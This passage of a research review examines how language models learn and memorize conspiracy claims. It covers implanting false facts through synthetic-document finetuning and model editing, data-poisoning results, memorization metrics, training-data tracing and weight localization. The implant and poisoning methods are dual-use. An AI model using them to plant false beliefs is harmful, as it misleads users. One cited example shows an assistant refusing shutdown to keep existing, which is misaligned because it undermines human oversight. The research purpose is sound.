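Krestnikov (2026), *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, tested whether training favors correct answers when such cues are absent. Krestnikov trained small models on 5,000 mathematics problems, each shown once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. The test measured the probability a model gave the correct solution as a share of the total for that solution and every wrong one that the program that generated the errors could have produced. A model that only matched frequencies would score 50%.

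When the errors were random, the correct solution got 59.0% in a model with 86 million weights. When a single false rule produced all the errors of a given type, the correct solution got 48.8%, slightly below 50% because the false solutions were slightly shorter. The difference held in models of up to 3 billion weights. The model preferred the false rule in 72% of comparisons when that rule supplied 60% of the solutions, and in 90% of comparisons when it supplied 80%. Krestnikov has no explanation for one exception, in which the model favored the correct solution over a false rule that altered only the first multiplication in a problem.

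The experiments used small models and mostly arithmetic, but the result suggests a difference between conspiracy theories. Stories that contradict one another, such as that Princess Diana was murdered and that she faked her death, resemble random errors, and each competes separately with one consistent official account. A theory that every site tells in the same way resembles the false rule. Such a theory can also have a disadvantage that Krestnikov's rule did not, which is that it conflicts with other text in the corpus. The claim that the Earth is flat conflicts with geography, navigation and astronomy, while a claim about what two officials said in private conflicts with very little.

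### Spillover from unusual texts

Learning a strange claim can also change what a model writes about other subjects. Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025), in *How New Data Permeates LLM Knowledge and How to Dilute It*, call this priming. They wrote 1,320 short texts, most of them odd, around 12 keywords, and trained models on one text at a time. One text says that people associate joy with the colour vermilion. After learning it, a model also gave vermilion as the colour of sand, polluted water and human skin. The priming score is the average factor by which a keyword becomes more probable after prompts $X$ on the same theme:

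$$S = \mathbb{E}_X\left[\frac{P_{\text{after}}(\text{keyword} \mid X)}{P_{\text{before}}(\text{keyword} \mid X)}\right].$$

The best predictor of this score was the probability the model assigned to the keyword in the text before training. Priming occurred when that probability was below about one in a thousand, with very little above that threshold. The pattern held for PaLM 2, Gemma and Llama models, and it appeared after only three presentations of a text, spaced 20 batches apart.

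How strongly training pushes on a surprising word does not fully explain priming. Priming rose with memorization in PaLM 2 but not in Gemma or Llama, and Sun and colleagues say they still do not understand the mechanism. They found two ways to reduce priming while the model still learned the text. Adding sentences that led up to the surprising word more gradually cut priming by a median of 75% in PaLM 2 and 50% in Gemma and Llama. Discarding the largest 8% of the weight changes cut it by 96% in PaLM 2.

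Conspiracy theories often link things that are rarely linked in other writing, such as phone masts and a virus. A model that learned this link might name phone masts as the cause of other illnesses too. Pretraining should produce a weaker effect than Sun and colleagues' experiment did, because they used batches of only eight passages, so one odd text made up an eighth of its batch.

### Implanting a false fact

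*Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) tested how deeply a model can learn a falsehood. The researchers implanted 24 false facts, one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B, a model that had already been through post-training, and compared three methods. The first was a set of persuasive standing instructions, the best of 20 sets that another model wrote. The second was model editing, which changes the weights that link a subject to an attribute. The third was finetuning on 40,000 ordinary web pages and 40,000 synthetic documents, such as news articles and textbook passages, that all describe a world in which the claim is true.

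A model can repeat a sentence without using it for anything else, so the researchers defined "belief depth" by three tests. For the false fact that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F (the usual figure is 350°F), they ran as follows:

- **Generality.** The model writes code for a smart oven, answers questions about safety in commercial bakeries, or estimates a bakery's maintenance budget. The researchers check whether its answers fit the false temperature.
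- **Robustness.** They tell the model that its training included something false and that it should reason from first principles, ask it to find the errors in a text that asserts the fact, or have a second model argue against the fact over four turns.
- **Internal representation.** They apply a linear probe, fitted to ordinary true and false statements, to see whether the model's activations for the false fact look like those for true ones.

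Instructions did well on generality, but the model's answers often dropped the fact when challenged. Editing did poorly on all three tests. It often implanted one consequence of a fact without the others, and many more edits did not help. Finetuning on documents passed all three tests for most facts. In debates, the finetuned models' answers defended the facts with details from the synthetic documents. In a separate test on Qwen3-32B, longer reasoning made almost no difference, and the reasoning switched sides partway through in 10% of cases or fewer.

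The exceptions were blatantly false claims. A model finetuned to accept that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law to solve physics problems, but correctly identified it as the error when asked to criticize a text that stated it. Slocum and colleagues also trained a stricter probe, on the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, to separate implanted falsehoods from true statements, and it detected the blatant falsehoods but not the most plausible ones.

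They then varied the documents to see what made the method work. Removing inconsistencies between the documents and stating the fact more directly both helped a lot, while making the documents look more realistic helped much less. The apparent credibility of the sources made no difference, since the results were the same whether the documents cited real institutions, invented ones or none. Replacing technical language with everyday language weakened the effect somewhat. With the total held at 40,000 documents, using more kinds of document hardly changed the answers to direct questions but greatly improved results on the tests of generality, as the account of paraphrases above would predict.

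The researchers put a notice at the top of every document saying that it was synthetic and meant to make models believe something false, and in another version they listed the false parts. Both warnings reduced belief in the blatant falsehoods but had little or no effect on the rest. This suggests that developers should not expect much from simply labeling conspiracy pages as false before training on them. It does not show that fact-checks spread the theories they rebut, because a fact-check spends most of its text on the true account, whereas these documents went on to assert the falsehood at length.

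Villegas-Suarez and colleagues finetuned Qwen on 12 false facts, using two kinds of training data. One kind came from a model instructed to assert the fact, and the other from a model given a coherent world in which the fact was true. Qwen asserted the falsehood after training on either kind, but it learned it more deeply from the second. After the first kind, its activations more often still favoured the true fact, and it gave more misaligned answers to unrelated questions for 11 of the 12 facts. Conspiracy sites supply the second kind of data, because they describe a world in which the conspiracy explains everything.

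### Which conspiracy claims are easy to learn

Slocum and colleagues sorted their facts by plausibility. The last column below gives invented conspiracy claims that seem comparable, none of which they tested.

| Kind of fact | Example they implanted | After finetuning on documents | Comparable conspiracy claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event after the model's training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | Survives challenge, and the strict probe misses every one | An operator hid a report on last week's bridge collapse |
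| Earlier event, conceivable but false | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | Survives challenge, and the strict probe misses three of five | Two companies secretly arranged a shortage in 2022 |
| Subtle technical falsehood | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Mostly survives challenge, but the strict probe detects it | Regulators hid that a vaccine preservative builds up in the body |
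| Blatant falsehood | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Weakens under challenge, and the strict probe detects it | Space agencies hide that the Earth is flat |

The comparison is rough because many of the facts in the first row deny that a surprising event happened, which the model was already likely to do, while a conspiracy claim usually adds a surprising event. The probability a model assigns to a claim also differs from how plausible a person finds it. The best predictor of success was the probability the model gave the false answer beforehand, which explained around 60% of the variation on most tests. People have been writing for decades that the Moon landings were staged, whereas hardly anyone has written that gravity follows an inverse cube law. A famous conspiracy theory may therefore start from a higher probability than its absurdity suggests, though the training data will also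 have included many rebuttals.

Conspiracy framings could also make implanted claims harder to dislodge. The second model in the debates attacked a false fact by pointing out contradictions, and a model that has learned a conspiracy framing could answer that the contradictions are part of the cover-up. This is a guess, because Slocum and colleagues studied only isolated facts and list not testing connected systems of belief as a limitation.

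Finetuning also differs from pretraining in ways that make a false claim easier to learn. It comes last, and Wei and colleagues' results suggest that text seen late in training has the most influence. Half of the finetuning documents are about one fact, whereas in pretraining a conspiracy theory is a tiny part of the mixture and appears alongside its rebuttals. The finetuned models brought up the implanted subject even when it was barely relevant. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) examined five implanted facts, including the cake temperature, and found that the training biased the model's activations towards the implanted subject. Mixing in unrelated text reduced the bias but also changed how strongly the model held the false fact.

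### How little text is enough

For the more plausible false claims, Slocum and colleagues' model began to treat the claim as true after training on 2,000 to 10,000 documents, or 1 to 5 million tokens. That would be less than a millionth of a 15-trillion-token corpus, but the training concentrated these documents, so the same number scattered through pretraining might not have the same effect.

Research on data poisoning, in which someone plants text in a corpus to change a model, seems more alarming. Krestnikov cites Souly and colleagues (2025), who found that the number of planted documents needed stays nearly constant as the corpus grows, so a larger corpus offers less protection than one would expect. This is hard to reconcile with Wei and colleagues' finding that a larger corpus dilutes a text. Part of the explanation may be that developers train larger models on larger corpora, and larger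 models learn more from each exposure, as both Chang and colleagues and Wei and colleagues observed.

The two lines of research also measure different things. A planted document succeeds if it produces the behaviour its author intended, which can be as narrow as a response to one unusual phrase, while a conspiracy claim competes with other accounts of the same event whenever the subject comes up. The 250 documents that have sufficed in some poisoning experiments are therefore evidence that a small amount of text can affect a large model, but they don't indicate how many articles it would take to make a model affirm that the Moon landings were staged.

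## Measuring how much has been memorized

Researchers can measure exactly whether a model can recite a passage from its training data, but they can measure only much more roughly whether it restates a claim or reuses a framing. The exact measures come from work on privacy and copyright, so the experiments use emails, encyclopedia articles and novels. Levy and colleagues studied conspiracy theories, but they relied on human judges rather than exact measures.

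### Reciting a passage

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, define two kinds of verbatim memorization. Suppose the training data contain an opening $c$ followed by a passage $x$, and let $\mathrm{Gen}(c)$ be the text that a model generates from $c$. The model has discoverably memorized $x$ if

$$\mathrm{Gen}(c) = x.$$

A model has extractably memorized $x$ if someone without access to the training data can construct a prompt $c'$ such that $\mathrm{Gen}(c') = x$. Discoverable memorization is easier to test because the researcher can prompt the model with the text's true opening. DFRLab's experiment with the RT article was close to a test of discoverable memorization, although the lab knew only that the article was in Common Crawl, not that Meta had kept it in Llama's training data.

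Nasr and colleagues count output as extracted only if it shares at least 50 consecutive tokens with the training data. They found no accidental overlap longer than 25 tokens in news articles newer than the data, and they doubled that figure to be safe. Both definitions detect only exact passages, and the 50-token threshold excludes tropes such as "false flag", which is two or three tokens long, however often they appear in the training data.

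### Counting attempts

Most tests of discoverable memorization use greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most probable token and so gives one fixed answer to each prompt. People who use a model usually get sampled text, which varies. Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, therefore replace the yes-or-no result with a probability. If $x$ consists of the tokens $x_1, \dots, x_k$, the chance that one attempt produces all of them is

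$$q = \prod_{t=1}^{k} P(x_t \mid c, x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}).$$

A researcher can calculate $q$ without generating anything, by feeding the passage to the model and reading off the probability of each token. The passage is $(n, p)$-discoverably extractable if $n$ attempts produce it at least once with probability $p$ or more:

$$1 - (1 - q)^n \ge p, \qquad \text{or} \qquad n \ge \frac{\log(1-p)}{\log(1-q)}.$$

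In one example, the open model Pythia 12B ranked the correct token first for 36 tokens in a row and second for the next one. Greedy decoding chose the wrong token at that point and did not return to the passage, but sampling reproduced the full passage 16.2% of the time. In a test on 10,000 emails from the energy company Enron, greedy decoding extracted 1.3% from Pythia 2.8B, and sampling could extract up to 9.04% given enough attempts.

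The same arithmetic applies to any output that a judge can recognize, including a conspiracy claim in any wording. Suppose that in 1% of its continuations of a prompt about the Moon landings, a model affirms that they were staged. The chance that 20 samples include at least one affirmation is $1 - 0.99^{20}$, or about 18%. To raise that chance to at least 95%, a tester needs 299 samples, since $\log 0.05 / \log 0.99 \approx 298.1$.

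| Chance of affirmation per sample | Chance of at least one in 20 samples | Samples needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 88% | 29 |
| 5% | 64% | 59 |
| 1% | 18% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2% | 2,995 |

A tester who sees no affirmation in 20 samples has learned little. Even a model that affirms the claim in 14% of its responses has about a 5% chance of producing that result. If a million people send a prompt that elicits the affirmation 1% of the time, about 10,000 of them will get it.

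A small set of prompts can also miss what a model has memorized. If one in a hundred of the ways people ask about the Moon landings leads the model to affirm the conspiracy theory, a tester who tries 20 random phrasings has an 18% chance of including one that does. Wording can greatly change how much a model reproduces. *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2020) reports that GPT-2, using greedy decoding, completed "3.14159" with the first 25 digits of π and "pi is 3.14159" with the first 799.

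### Memorized or predictable

A model can also complete a passage it has never seen if the passage is predictable enough. To measure how often this happens, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, gave OLMo 2 32B the openings of 5,000 Wikipedia passages from its training data and 5,000 from articles newer than that data. The model produced the next 10 tokens exactly for 7.5% of the training passages and about 1.8% of the new ones, so predictability could account for roughly a quarter of the apparent memorization. With 50 tokens, the rates were 0.74% and 0.04%.

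Cooper and colleagues propose a rule based on this comparison. The researcher scores control passages the model has not seen, sets a threshold that very few of them exceed, and counts a training passage as memorized only if its score is higher. They applied a version of this rule to Llama 3.1 70B, using controls from recent books by the same authors. In that test, 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code* cleared the threshold, but the model would produce only 12.3% of the novel word for word within 100,000 attempts. They therefore call a text extractably memorized only if it clears the threshold and a realistic number of attempts will produce it.

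Good controls are hard to find for conspiracy texts. An article about last week's bridge collapse is new, but it may copy stock paragraphs that appear many times in the training data. Cooper and colleagues had this problem with a recent *Hunger Games* novel that quotes Edgar Allan Poe, so they removed the quotations from the control. A conspiracy article would no longer be comparable if its framing were removed. The more widely a framing has spread, the harder it is to find a text that uses it but resembles nothing in the training data.

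### Leaving a text out

Counterfactual memorization is the change in a model's performance on a text when that text is left out of training. Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, define it as

$$\mathrm{mem}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{S \ni x}\big[M(A(S), x)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{S \not\ni x}\big[M(A(S), x)\big],$$

where $S$ is a random subset of the corpus, $A(S)$ is a model trained on it, and $M$ is the share of tokens in $x$ that the model predicts correctly. They trained 400 small models for each of three corpora, each model on a random quarter of about two million documents. For any document, roughly 100 models had seen it and 300 had not, so a single set of models gave a score for every document.

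A news report about a school suspending a student scored 0.28, while a website's template-generated notices about stock options scored below 0.04. Among documents with near-duplicates, the score fell as the number of duplicates rose (a correlation of −0.39). The measure is meant to ignore common knowledge in this way, but a widely copied conspiracy article would also score low, even if every model had memorized it, because the models trained without one copy would have been trained on others.

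The definition can detect a framing if the researcher leaves out a whole group of documents. Let $D$ be the corpus, $G$ all its documents from conspiracy sites, and $F$ the rate at which a model uses the framing when it writes about events too recent for the corpus. The effect of $G$ is then

$$\Delta_G = \mathbb{E}\big[F(A(D))\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[F(A(D \setminus G))\big].$$

This comparison doesn't require matching text, though someone still has to recognize the framing in the output. Zhang and colleagues did not try it, and their method takes too much computation for large models. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022) rejects counterfactual measures because they can require hundreds or thousands of training runs. A comparison for one group of texts would need far fewer. Wei and colleagues inserted texts into training data at random, which already allows causal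 estimates in models of up to 8 billion weights.

### Scoring new wording

The simplest way to allow for changed wording is to count edits. *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (2025) describes a measure that divides the number of edits between an output and a training text by their length, and treats a low enough result as a match. Hayes and colleagues similarly extend their definition to cover any output within a distance $\varepsilon$ of the passage. Such measures detect a copied paragraph with a few changed words, but not a paraphrase. For example, they wouldn't match "NASA staged the Moon landing" with "the Apollo footage came from a film studio", because the two have almost no words in common.

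*Memorization in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2025) lists two looser tests. One checks for shared keywords, which would match a rebuttal as readily as the claim it rebuts. The other uses a second language model to judge whether the output reformulates or summarizes the training text. This can detect a paraphrased claim, and a researcher could use the same model to check for a framing, but the results depend on the quality of the model's judgment.

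Models very often learn facts and styles without memorizing verbatim any of the documents that contain them, according to *FictionalQA* (2025), a dataset for comparing knowledge of a text's content with verbatim recall. Models also retain some memory of a text's wording before they can recite it. Models trained by Wei and colleagues began to favour an inserted sentence over its paraphrase after as few as four copies.

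A measure of copying can fall while a measure of similarity in meaning rises. *Mitigating Memorization Where It Happens* (2026) describes a method that alters a model's activations to stop it from reciting training text. In one test on Pythia 2.8B, exact reproduction fell, but the share of outputs that closely resembled the original in meaning without copying it rose from 30.7% to 35.6%. Some of that resemblance may be legitimate, since texts on the same subject are often similar. But a developer who applied this method to a hoax site's articles and checked only for copying might report success while the model's outputs still contained the site's claims.

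### GPT-2 and 17 conspiracy topics

Levy and colleagues started with 257 Wikipedia pages in conspiracy-theory categories. They showed each topic to ten crowd workers and kept the 17 for which at least six had heard of a related theory. The topics include 9/11, the Holocaust, climate change, Area 51, Pearl Harbor and the death of Marilyn Monroe. They wrote a short neutral prompt for each, such as "The Holocaust is". For the flat Earth theory they used "The Earth is", so the prompt would not reveal the theory.

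GPT-2 produced 20 continuations of 50 tokens for each prompt, 340 in all. Seven workers compared each one with a passage describing the known theories on its topic and voted on whether it affirmed any of them. A continuation counted as affirming a theory if yes votes outnumbered no votes by at least two, which with seven voters required at least five yes votes. The researchers then checked these continuations themselves. The results below are for the default temperature of 1.

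| Version of GPT-2 | Weights | Continuations affirming a theory | Approximate number out of 340 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 117 million | A little over 1% | 4 |
| Medium | 345 million | About 5% | 17 |
| Large | 762 million | Nearly 10% | 33 |

Levy and colleagues then varied the temperature for GPT-2 Large. The share of affirmations generally rose as the temperature fell from 1 to 0.25, with clear increases for six topics: UFOs, 9/11, the Holocaust, the flat Earth, the Illuminati and the Moon landing. The share fell slightly under greedy decoding. The researchers infer that GPT-2 had learned other information more strongly than the conspiracy theory for some topics. But greedy decoding is deterministic, so the 20 continuations of each prompt should be identical. That leaves about 17 different texts, so a single topic could account for the slight fall.

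A second experiment tried to replace the human judges. The researchers gave GPT-2 Large the prompt "The conspiracy theory is that" and collected 5,000 continuations at each of three temperatures, keeping only the first sentence. One says that the US government has a secret programme to create a super-soldier who can escape from any prison. They searched Google for each sentence and measured how many short word sequences it shared with the first page of results. They also calculated the sentence's perplexity,

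$$\mathrm{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{k}\sum_{t=1}^{k}\log P(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})\right),$$

which is low when the model finds the text easy to predict. Sentences with lower perplexity tended to overlap more with the search results. The relationship was strong at temperatures of 0.4 and 0.7 and much weaker at 1. At the two lower temperatures, it was also weaker when the researchers calculated perplexity with the smaller versions of GPT-2.

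At lower temperatures, three programs that score emotional tone all gave the invented theories more negative scores, though the difference was not statistically significant for one of them. Continuations on the same topic were also more alike at lower temperatures and in larger models, which Levy and colleagues take as another sign of memorization.

### From affirmation to memorization

Levy and colleagues conclude that many conspiracy theories are deeply rooted in GPT-2. Their experiment, like *TruthfulQA*, measures what a model tends to assert. It gives no evidence about verbatim memorization because they could not search the training data and did not separate copied text from generalized text.

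The results are good evidence that GPT-2 learned the more specific theories in training. If a prompt mentions only the Moon landing and the model writes that NASA filmed it in a studio, the model is very unlikely to have invented the same story by chance. The evidence is weaker for simpler claims. After "The Earth is", a model only has to write "flat" to match a known theory. And a model that had learned to frame events as hoaxes, but hadn't learned the particular theory, would sometimes do so after "The Holocaust is", and the judges would match this to Holocaust denial.

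Cooper and colleagues' method suggests a way to separate these possibilities. A researcher could add prompts about events with no well-known hoax theory, such as the Battle of Hastings, and count how often the model calls them staged. If the rate were nearly as high as for the Moon landing, most of the effect would come from the framing. The experiment had no such control, so its results for size and temperature are also ambiguous. Larger models memorize more, but they also write more coherently, and five of seven judges are more likely to recognize a theory in coherent text. A lower temperature favours any continuation that was already probable, whether or not the model had memorized it.

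The Google test has the same weakness. A sentence made of common phrases has low perplexity and overlaps with many web pages, so the two measures would tend to agree for ordinary sentences about gardening too. Google's index also differs from GPT-2's training data, and a page that matches a sentence may be debunking the theory.

These results are still a useful measure of how often one early base model affirmed well-known theories after neutral prompts. They can't be generalized to current assistants, which are far larger and have been post-trained. Later research on memorization has often used material other than conspiracy theories. None of the 17 papers in *The First Workshop on Large Language Model Memorization (L2M2)* (2025) mentions conspiracy theories in its title, though one compares models' political leanings with those of their training data.

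### Searching the training data

When the corpus is public, a researcher can search it for the source of an output. *Infini-gram* (Liu, Min and colleagues, 2024) describes a search engine that stores a list of every position in the corpus, sorted alphabetically by the text that begins there. All occurrences of "they don't want you to know" are next to each other in this list, so the program can count them by finding only the first and the last. On a corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens, this takes less than 20 milliseconds on average. The program can also retrieve the documents that contain a phrase or a combination of phrases.

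Searching infini-gram for a paraphrased trope returns no matches or a few irrelevant ones. A researcher can get further by searching for combinations, such as any of several words for aircraft together with any of several words for poison, but has to think of the words first. Short matches are also weak evidence of memorization by themselves, because they are common in original writing. When researchers compared human-written text with a corpus that did not contain it, half of all tokens followed a run of at least six tokens that did appear in the corpus.

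Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, built a tool on top of infini-gram that traces a model's whole answer through all 4.6 trillion tokens of its training data in about 4.5 seconds. It works in five steps:

1. It finds every stretch of the answer that appears word for word in the training data and is not part of a longer match. A stretch cannot run past the end of a sentence.
2. It multiplies together the frequencies of the tokens in each stretch and keeps those with the lowest products, which are mostly long or contain rare words. For an answer of 450 tokens, it keeps 23.
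3. It retrieves up to ten documents for each stretch.
4. It merges overlapping stretches and repeated documents.
5. It ranks the documents by how much of their vocabulary they share with the prompt and the answer.

Suppose a model writes, "Those white lines overhead are how they dose the rest of us." This sentence may be new, so OLMoTrace would probably return fragments such as "the rest of us", from documents on any topic. The last step ranks pages about chemtrails higher, but only if an exact match has already retrieved them. If the model had written a standard sentence from a fringe site, the tool would return the site and any fact-checks that quote the sentence. Liu and colleagues warn that a match does not show that a document caused the output.

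*Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) measured how rewording affects this kind of search, using computer code as a proxy. The researchers renamed variables in code snippets and checked how high each tool ranked the true source. OLMoTrace did better than the rival method on 7-token snippets, which seldom contained a renamed variable. On snippets longer than 15 tokens, it scored about 30 to 45 percentage points lower, because each new name broke the match into short pieces that many documents share.

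### Estimating influence

Influence functions do not compare words. They estimate how a model's behaviour would change if a training passage counted for slightly more. Let $f(\theta)$ be the log-probability that a model with weights $\theta$ gives to some output, and $\ell_i(\theta)$ its loss on training passage $i$. The influence of the passage on the output is

$$I_i = -\nabla f(\theta)^{\top} H^{-1} \nabla \ell_i(\theta).$$

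The two gradients describe how the output's probability and the passage's loss respond to small changes in each weight. $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss, and its inverse accounts for how much changing the weights would raise the loss on the rest of the corpus. If $I_i$ is positive, more training on the passage would make the output more probable. Such a passage could be a paraphrase, or a text on another subject that argues in the same way.

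Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, approximated the calculation for models with up to 52 billion weights. In one example, an AI assistant refuses to let people shut it down and writes that it would like to continue existing. For a model with 810 million weights, the most influential passages came from texts about church history and Israeli politics and matched the answer only in strings such as "continue existing". For the 52-billion-weight model, the top passage came from a science-fiction novel in which a computer pleads with its crew to stay, and another described a man close to death in a desert. Both passages had a theme similar to the answer's but shared few words with it.

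Influence functions might likewise trace a large model's paraphrase of a trope to texts that express the same idea in different words, which neither infini-gram nor OLMoTrace can find. Grosse and colleagues did not test this on conspiracy material, and they found that a passage's influence fell almost to zero when it mentioned the key phrases in the opposite order from the output. A text that names the agency before the assassination might therefore appear to have no influence on an output that names the assassination first.

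The estimates are also uncertain. They describe small changes around the finished weights, so they can miss larger reorganizations during training. Grosse and colleagues covered only some of each model's weights, searched only a fraction of the corpus, and left out post-training. *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) tested the method on several tasks and found that it performed poorly in most settings. Passages with large gradients can also dominate the results, so *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) rescales the scores.

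*Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2024) compared influence estimates with text search for a model with 8 billion weights, using a corpus the size of C4. Text search was better at finding passages that state a given fact, while the influence method was better at finding passages that change the model's prediction. The two sets of passages overlapped more for better models. Search is therefore the better starting point for finding documents that make a conspiracy claim, but explaining why a model repeats the claim requires some estimate of influence.

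Even a reliable estimate might not identify a single source. Grosse and colleagues found that influence on a typical output is usually spread over many passages rather than concentrated in a few. If this also holds for conspiracy tropes, removing one site from the corpus would change a model's behaviour very little.

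## Locating conspiracy knowledge inside the model

If developers knew which weights lead a model to affirm that the Moon landings were staged, they might be able to change only those weights. Researchers have worked on this kind of localization for years, but mostly with encyclopedia facts, memorized passages and invented personal details. The little work on conspiracy theories looks at activations rather than weights.

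Most language models are transformers, which process text in a stack of layers. Every token has a list of activations, its hidden state, and each layer adds two things to it. Attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and a smaller network called an MLP processes each token separately. If $h^{(l)}$ is a token's hidden state after layer $l$, and $a^{(l)}$ and $m^{(l)}$ are the contributions of attention and the MLP, then

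$$h^{(l)} = h^{(l-1)} + a^{(l)} + m^{(l)}.$$

Because each layer adds to the state rather than replacing it, a later layer can reinforce or cancel what an earlier one contributed.

### Causal tracing and model editing

The best-known attempt to locate facts dates from 2022 and used models that are now old and small. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, introduced causal tracing, which runs the model three times on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown":

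1. **Clean run.** The model reads the prompt and gives "Seattle" a high probability. The researcher saves every hidden state.
2. **Corrupted run.** The researcher adds random noise to the input for "Space Needle", so that the model can no longer tell which landmark the prompt is about. The probability of "Seattle" falls to $P_*$.
3. **Restored run.** The researcher adds the same noise but puts back one saved state, at one token and one layer, and lets the model finish. The probability is now $P_{*,h}$.

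The difference $P_{*,h} - P_*$ is the state's indirect effect. If restoring one state brings back most of the lost probability, that state carries information the model needs for the answer.

Adding noise to the subject's name lowered GPT-2 XL's probability of giving the correct answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points across 1,000 facts. Restoring one state in a middle layer, at the last token of the name, recovered 8.7 points. MLPs contributed far more than attention at that token. Meng and colleagues inferred that middle-layer MLPs work like a lookup table, using a subject's name to retrieve stored properties of the subject.

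They tested this by editing the table. Their method, ROME, treats one MLP weight matrix $W$ as a store that turns a key $k$ into a value $Wk$. To move the Space Needle to Paris, it takes the activations for "Space Needle" as the key $k_*$, averaged over many short random openings. It then searches for a value $v_*$ that makes "Paris" the most probable answer, and changes the matrix to

$$\hat{W} = W + \frac{(v_* - Wk_*)(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}}{(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}k_*},$$

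where $C$ summarizes the keys that occur in ordinary text and limits interference with other facts. Multiplying $\hat{W}$ by $k_*$ gives exactly $v_*$. After such edits, GPT-2 XL preferred the new answer to the old one for 96.4% of rephrased prompts. It still preferred the correct answer for 75.4% of prompts about similar subjects, compared with 78.1% before the edits.

ROME changes one fact at a time. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues extended it in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022) to create MEMIT, which spreads many changes over several layers. After 10,000 MEMIT edits, GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, gave the new answer to 96.7% of the questions. Its accuracy on unrelated facts fell only from 27.0% to 26.6%, whereas 10,000 separate ROME edits reduced it to 0.9%. MEMIT also does damage when applied repeatedly. In *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic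 Forgetting* (2024), a long series of single MEMIT edits steadily changed GPT-J's answers about neighbouring subjects.

### Where a fact is and where an edit works

In GPT-J, causal tracing results barely predict whether an edit at a given layer will succeed, so ROME's success does not confirm that tracing finds where a fact is stored. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) traced 652 facts, edited each one at several layers, and compared the tracing effect at each layer with the success of the edit there. The correlation was slightly negative (−0.13) at layer 6, ROME's default, and close to zero at most other layers. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%.

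Tracing was hardly more useful for choosing where to erase a fact. Hase and colleagues suggest that because information builds up across layers, a strong enough change in one layer can override what several others contribute. Therefore, if a developer edits a layer and the model stops calling the Moon landings staged, this does not show that the claim was stored in that layer. The experiments covered only short factual prompts, and Hase and colleagues warn that other kinds of knowledge may behave differently.

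Earlier studies also had no way of knowing where a model stored a fact. In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by choosing the location themselves. They continued pretraining OLMo models with 1 billion and 7 billion weights on the personal details of invented people. Most of the weights were eligible to store these details, but each group of profiles could change only its own randomly chosen 5% of the eligible weights. They then applied several methods for removing the details and measured how well each method's changes identified the weights that had stored them, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

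For email addresses in the smaller model, the best existing method scored 0.515, although it suppressed the addresses well in the model's output. A simple method that was given the correct weights scored 0.915. After further training on other personal details, the model leaked fewer of the removed addresses if they had been removed with the second method, but the two methods held up equally well for numerical details such as phone numbers. Precise localization would therefore be useful, but current methods don't provide it. The test is hard, because storage weights scattered at random are probably more difficult to find than anything ordinary training produces. Boglioni and colleagues also accept that memories in an ordinary model may not have a compact location.

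Some other recent results favor localization more. In *CLUE* (2025), methods that first selected part of the model to change preserved more of its other abilities than broader finetuning did, when both were used to remove hazardous knowledge of biology and computer security. This is compatible with the less favorable results, since changing fewer weights can limit damage even if those weights don't hold the knowledge. *Storage Is Not Strategy* (2026) accordingly treats evidence about location as only one input in deciding which weights to change. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) kept the data and removal methods fixed, varied only the model, and found that removal did less harm when the model represented the unwanted and wanted knowledge more separately. For conspiracy theories, the harm would depend on how much the representation of a claim overlaps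 with that of its rebuttal, which nobody seems to have measured.

### Memorized passages

A memorized article is a different target from a fact, because the model has to produce a particular sequence of words. Stoehr, Gordon and colleagues (2024), in *Localizing Paragraph Memorization in Language Models*, studied GPT-Neo 125M, a small open model. They compared 442 paragraphs from its training data that it could complete exactly for 50 tokens with 12,422 that it mostly could not. Memorization was spread over many layers and components. But the gradients, which measure how much each weight affects the loss on a paragraph, were distributed differently for memorized paragraphs, with more of the effect in the lower layers. (The paper is inconsistent about whether these gradients are larger or smaller in absolute terms.)

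One notable attention head, in a low layer, attended mainly to rare tokens, and changing a single distinctive word could disrupt a recitation. In one paragraph, replacing the word "email" about 20 tokens before the continuation left only the continuation's first few tokens correct. Stoehr and colleagues also stopped the model from reciting by changing only the 0.1% of weights with the largest gradients, while changing a random 0.1% did not work.

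This result is less encouraging for conspiracy material than for copyright. When a changed word stopped the model from reproducing a memorized paragraph, the model usually wrote a sensible alternative, which the researchers treat as a paraphrase. The model could therefore still repeat a conspiracy claim without the exact wording. A component that responds to rare tokens could help to retrieve an article about the Illuminati, but it may help less with a framing, which consists mostly of common words.

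Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, took a more general approach that needs no list of memorized texts. Curvature measures how sharply the loss rises as the weights move in some direction. For one memorized passage, a few directions are very sharp, because a small change spoils the recitation. But these directions differ from passage to passage, so they mostly vanish in an average over many texts. Directions that serve many texts stay curved in the average. The researchers therefore split each weight matrix into components,

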